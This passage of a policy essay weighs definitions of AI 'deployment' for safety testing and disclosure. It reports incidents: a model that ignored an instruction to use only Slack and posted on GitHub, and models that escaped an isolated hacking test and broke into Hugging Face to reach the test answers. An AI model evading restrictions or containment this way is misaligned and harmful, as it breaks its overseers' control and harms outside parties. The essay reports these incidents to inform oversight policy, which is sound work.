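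The objection is still partly right, because the early tests miss things. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal deployment of a model designed to work on its own for long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It had posted on the public site GitHub after OpenAI told it to use only Slack, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed limited internal use. It said it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluation and deployment, partly by testing models on longer tasks. A company needs both the tests and a cautious first period of internal use, which it must be willing to stop.

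### The Hugging Face attack began during a test

The day after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that a more capable unreleased model and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, they then broke into Hugging Face, which held the answers to the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new plane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

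eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had disclosed that their models reached real organisations during evaluations. In September another OpenAI model got limited internet access during training, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

These incidents support the claim that unreleased models can harm outsiders, which in April 2025 was still largely a forecast. They support the proposed remedy less strongly. Requiring OpenAI to test its models before internal use would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models were already being tested when their isolation and supervision failed. Before a company tests how dangerous a model is, it therefore has to show that it can contain the model.

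Pressure to release on time may have made the supervision worse. According to emails the New York Times reviewed, two employees warned senior managers that nobody was watching the tests of the newest models closely enough. Managers told them to move the tests along as fast as possible so the models could come out on schedule, and the employees said no extra precautions followed (Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*). If that account is accurate, a promise to test before release can do harm when the release date is fixed and testing must finish before it.

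OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. In August it required staff to pause suspicious activity by its stronger models if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases a goal, so outsiders cannot yet hold it to that standard. By November it was training frontier models without live internet access. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

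InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reported a proposal from OpenAI's leaders that would make the release date matter even less. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability, whether they meant to sell the model, use it themselves or keep training it.

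The level is hard to measure. OpenAI suggests relying mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A company would also have to know in advance that a model was about to cross that level. The best available method is to train and test something smaller first, as OpenAI did in August 2026 while it kept its largest planned run on hold.

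## Which definition best fits the risks and the releases?

OpenAI's proposal would tie safety checks to what a model can do, regardless of who has access to it. Most current promises and laws depend on access instead, so a good definition of deployment should start at the point where access becomes dangerous. That point is hard to set because danger grows gradually with access.

### More users, more attempts at misuse

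Suppose that a fraction q of a model's users would seriously try to misuse it, for instance to build a biological weapon, and that each user decides independently. The chance that none of N users tries is (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^N. This chance matters because a single person with a powerful enough technology can cause devastation, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out.

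The values of q in this table are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Who has access | Users (N) | Share who would try (q) | Expected number who try | Chance that at least one tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 50 | 1 in a million | 0.00005 | 0.005% |
| Subscribers | 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Free users | 100 million | 1 in a million | 100 | Practically certain |
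| Self-selected subscribers | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

The last row reflects the possibility that someone planning an attack has more reason than a casual user to pay for the strongest model. If so, a paywall could reduce the number of users but raise the share who are planning attacks.

There is no point in this arithmetic at which a release becomes public. While the number of users is small, ten times as many users means roughly ten times the risk. If q is one in a million, the chance of at least one attempt passes 50% at about 693,000 users. Beyond a few million users, an attempt is nearly certain, and adding more only increases the number of attempts.

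A count of customers can also understate how many people have access, because one customer may be a large organisation. If 50 companies each gave 1,000 employees access, the chance would be 4.9%, nearly a thousand times the figure for 50 individual testers.

### What the number of users leaves out

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage each attack does. In its models, AI increased the risk through all four, and no single one was key. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but the breakdown shows how much a user count omits.

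Vetting lowers q, though nobody knows by how much. Safeguards and monitoring lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. In OpenAI's tests, the general GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of sensitive cyber requests, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. If attempts at misuse succeeded at those rates and q stayed at one in a million for both groups, 100 million users of the general model would produce 1.5 successes on average, while 10,000 vetted users of the specialised model would produce about 0.01. The restricted release would lead to about 150 times fewer successes, even though its model refuses very few sensitive requests.

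That comparison makes both releases look safer than they are. A determined attacker rephrases a refused request and tries again, so 1.5% is too low for the general model. A thief who gets into one vetted account can use the specialised model, even if the other 9,999 users are honest.

The harm each user could do also depends on the model's capability. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of cyber skills, while GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 40.7. A thousand people with the stronger model could be more dangerous than several thousand with the weaker one. Different users of the same model may also get different capabilities. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes publishing weights that give everyone the general abilities and unlock the restricted ones only for people with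 a key. A company that did this would make both a public and a restricted release with the same file.

The formula fails for risks from the model's own conduct. If no outsider has access, N is zero and so is the calculated risk, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer had them. This kind of risk depends on how long the model runs and what it can reach. Staff may let a model change experimental code or launch training runs, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that outside customers never get these permissions. Internal use can also last a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

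### Release as a matter of degree

Well before ChatGPT, researchers were looking for options between publishing a model and withholding it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described "central access licensing", in which people use a capability on the owner's computers, under the owner's terms, without getting the code. OpenAI tried another option in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied the risks between releases.

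Solaiman used that case in her 2023 paper on the gradient of release, which treats gating, or choosing who may use a model, as a separate decision from the technical means of access. She also thought that wider reach raises the chance of harm. Gating can fail, however, because approved users can share passwords or files. Stability AI, for example, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, before the company had published them.

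*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access. A release makes a model available, while access depends on whether people have the money, skill and tools to use it. Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but the paper estimates that the processors to run it cost at least $200,000. Far more people may be able to use a closed model with a simple chat page, including malicious people with few computer skills. As access widens, more people benefit, more could do harm, and the company has more activity to monitor. "Open" and "closed" are therefore poor guides to how many people a model exposes to risk.

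A formal argument also supports the middle of the gradient. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models release as a game in which the AI company moves first and chooses whether to publish a model, withhold it or give defenders a head start. For a model like Mythos Preview, the best choice was a head start of about 168 days, which cut the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release. Some head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the variations tested. The 168-day figure depends heavily on the paper's assumptions, and Anthropic in fact launched a guarded model of the same class two months after announcing Mythos Preview.

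If intermediate stages are often the safest, rules shouldn't push companies to skip them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise suggests that different levels of risk may call for gradual, gated or hosted release. But a company that promises to test a model "before deployment" needs to know which day counts as deployment, and a gradient of release stages doesn't settle that.

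### Five definitions and six releases

There are five plausible places to start counting:

- General availability: the company offers the model as a finished product to any customer who wants it.
- Public accessibility: anyone can use the model, whatever the company calls it. This is the definition in the parliamentarians' letter to Google.
- Outside use: someone outside the company uses the model for a purpose other than testing it.
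- Outside access: anyone outside the company gets the model, including testers.
- Any use: anyone uses the model for practical work, including the company's own staff.

The table applies them to five releases and one model that never leaves the company.

| Case | General availability | Public accessibility | Outside use | Outside access | Any use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, by the end of March 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
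| Deep research, Pro subscribers only | Arguable, since anyone could buy it but OpenAI called the release limited | Yes, if a paid service is public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra's first customers | No | No | Yes, once they used it for their own work | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous model on a public comparison site | No | Yes, though visitors can't choose it | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
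| Model that only staff use | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Waiting for the finished product, or for the public

The practical advantage of general availability is that the model has mostly stopped changing by then, so a single report can describe the version most customers will use. But this definition doesn't clearly cover any of the six cases, and the company controls the date. A company could keep calling a model experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.0 Pro, and so avoid its duties.

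Defining deployment as public accessibility removes that excuse. It is also easy to check, because anyone with a browser can find out whether a model is open to everyone. The definition probably covers paid tiers, although the letter from PauseAI UK refers to "anyone on the internet" and a company could argue that a $200 plan doesn't fit that description.

Its main gap is that it misses restricted releases, such as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber. A company could also exploit this gap by requiring users of a public model to fill in a form and approving nearly everyone who does. That would hardly change q. A narrow release also doesn't always reflect caution. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argued that a shortage of computing power probably contributed to Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview.

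### Anonymous models on public websites

Some companies let the public try a model before announcing it. The best-known place for this is LMArena, the leaderboard that Gemini 2.5 Pro topped at its launch. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena's *FAQ* says that some of these models are pre-release versions under codenames, which visitors can try "often before they appear anywhere else".

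Developers commonly test unreleased models on LMArena. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found as many as 27 private models from Meta on the site in a single month before the launch of Llama 4. They objected that a few favoured companies could test many versions and publish only the best score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that any developer may submit as many private versions as capacity allows. Neither side disputes that the public was using models their makers had not released. According to Singh and colleagues, a company never has to release a model it tests there.

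Google seems to have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro this way. According to TestingCatalog's *Evidence mounts for Google to reveal a new Gemini model*, visitors noticed a strong model called "Nebula" shortly before the launch, and it identified itself as Google's. Analytics Vidhya's *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump* later identified Nebula as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither is a strong source, but Google's launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, supports them. It announced that the model was debuting at the top of the leaderboard, so people must have voted on it before the launch. On a literal reading of the parliamentarians' definition, Google had therefore deployed the model before 25 March, the date in their own letter.

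This conflicts with the policy of the site, now called Arena. As of April 2026, that policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, defines a model as "unreleased" if its weights are not open and it has no public API or service. LMSYS (2024), which ran the site at the time, used the same definition in March 2024. A model that every visitor to the site can use can therefore still count as unreleased.

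One can fairly argue that these trials are testing. Visitors can't choose the codenamed model, so an attacker would have to keep asking questions until it happened to appear. Arena shares the conversations with the developer and removes the model once its rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If 1,000 different people cast those votes and q is one in a million, the chance that at least one of them is an attacker is about 0.1%. A popular model may get many more votes, but its exposure is still small compared with that of a chatbot anyone can use all day.

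The same policy makes Google's position on experimental releases harder to defend. Arena's leaderboard now lists only models that are "generally available to the public", and Arena gives the Gemini app as an example of a qualifying service. If that rule applied in March 2025, the ranking Google advertised for its model was open only to public models.

Anonymous releases on OpenRouter, a platform where developers get access to many companies' models, are harder to defend as tests. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) counted 20 anonymous releases by nine companies across three such channels in 2025 and 2026. One of them, Ox Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. It was free and could use software tools. Developers could choose it and connect it to their own programs, and GeekPark (2026) reported that some were using it to fix code. Six days after it appeared, the Chinese company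 Zhipu revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi's list also includes OpenAI's Polaris Alpha, which became GPT-5.1.

Developers who repair their own code with a model are using it, even if its maker mainly wants their feedback. They can't look up a safety report because they don't know which model they have. About 300 attempts to trick Ox Alpha into identifying itself failed, and another model in Xi's sample stayed anonymous for more than eight months. A company could solve this by publishing the model's test results under its codename.

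### Use by outsiders, or any access at all?

Of the five definitions, outside use best fits the purpose of a public report. It covers experimental versions, paid tiers and restricted releases without treating safety testers as customers. Under this definition, deployment starts when people outside the company begin to depend on the model, which is also when they first need to know its dangers. The definition is close to California's definition of "deploy", so companies already have to work with something like it.

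The definition's weak point is the word "testing", because a company could call its first customers testers or design partners. The best check is whether outsiders may use the model's answers in their own work, so a rule could limit the testing exception to people whose contracts forbid this.

By that criterion, the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were users. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* adds that outside researchers got no access to Mythos and had to work with public models. It would be odd to call the programme a test when it excluded the independent researchers best placed to test the model.

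Anonymous models remain a borderline case. A short blind trial on Arena is mostly testing, although visitors may ask about their own problems. But an anonymous model that people can select and build into their own software is in use.

The outside-access definition avoids these arguments because it applies whatever an outsider's reason for having the model. But it would discourage outside testing. If giving a model to UK AISI counted as deployment, a company would have to finish its assessment before UK AISI could contribute to it. The company might also have to publish a report on a model that it later abandons. Companies would probably give outsiders access later, or give it to fewer of them.

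A company could also get around this definition by hiring the outsiders as contractors. There is also no agreed line between internal and external use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* quotes one definition under which a model is still internal if "a few external experts" can use it, and another, from Meta, under which only the company's own personnel can.

### Counting the company's own staff

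The "any use" definition is the only one of the five that covers a model used only by staff, so it fits the risks from a model's own conduct and from theft of its weights much better than the others. It would have applied to GPT-4 six months earlier than any definition based on public release.

Internal use is a poor trigger for a public report, though, because companies use many versions internally and discard most of them. It would be better to give the public and regulators different information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends disclosing a model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safety measures around it and who oversees it. Some of this could go into public system cards and the rest into private reports to regulators.

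A company could avoid this definition by calling practical work "research" or "evaluation". Outsiders would find that harder to detect than a false label on a product, because they can't see the work. Even an honest company would need separate rules for tests, since the Hugging Face attack began during a test.

### Duties that grow with access

Since no single starting point fits every risk, a rule could add duties as access widens. It might look like this:

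| Step | Duties that begin before this step |
|---|---|
| Staff use the model for practical work | Tests of the model's own conduct, protection of the weights, a private report to a regulator |
| Outside testers get access | Contracts that limit what they may do, and information about known dangers |
| The first outsider uses the model for other purposes | Dangerous-capability evaluations, tests of safeguards, a public report |
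| The company opens access much more widely or loosens the safeguards | New tests of the safeguards for the new users, an update to the report |

This matches the risks more closely than a single definition can. A trial with 50 people would no longer carry the same duties as a launch to 100 million, so a company would have less reason to skip the trial. The company would also have to reassess its safeguards when a model moves from partners to the public.

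Capability would still matter at every step. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would let people use weaker systems freely, but allow access to the most capable ones only if users proved their identity, their use was logged and their access could be revoked. Unlike a scale based on access alone, it would also set a capability limit above which nobody should build or deploy a system, however few people had access.

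Four steps are less clear than one starting point because they give companies more words to argue about. "Much more widely" in the last row is as vague as "significant" in the White House promises or "small scale" in Google's framework. Another developer promises in its framework to take account of the "narrower availability" of models it isn't considering for external release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that promise and gives the company 25% for its proof that its safeguards are sufficient. One criticism is that the company doesn't explain how much less proof an internal model needs.

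Exact numbers would remove the vagueness but make the rule easier to evade. If the heavier duties began at 1,000 accounts, a company could stop at 999, and some of those accounts could belong to firms with 100,000 employees. Outsiders also rarely know how many people have access to a restricted model, so they couldn't check whether the company had reached the threshold.

Most of this problem can be avoided if the steps depend on events rather than the size of a release. Whether an outsider has started using a model for their own work is a question of fact, though sometimes a disputed one. If the public report is due at that point, however many users there are, the vaguest boundary matters much less. A company and its critics might still disagree about whether a later expansion was large enough to need new tests, but users would already have the main results.
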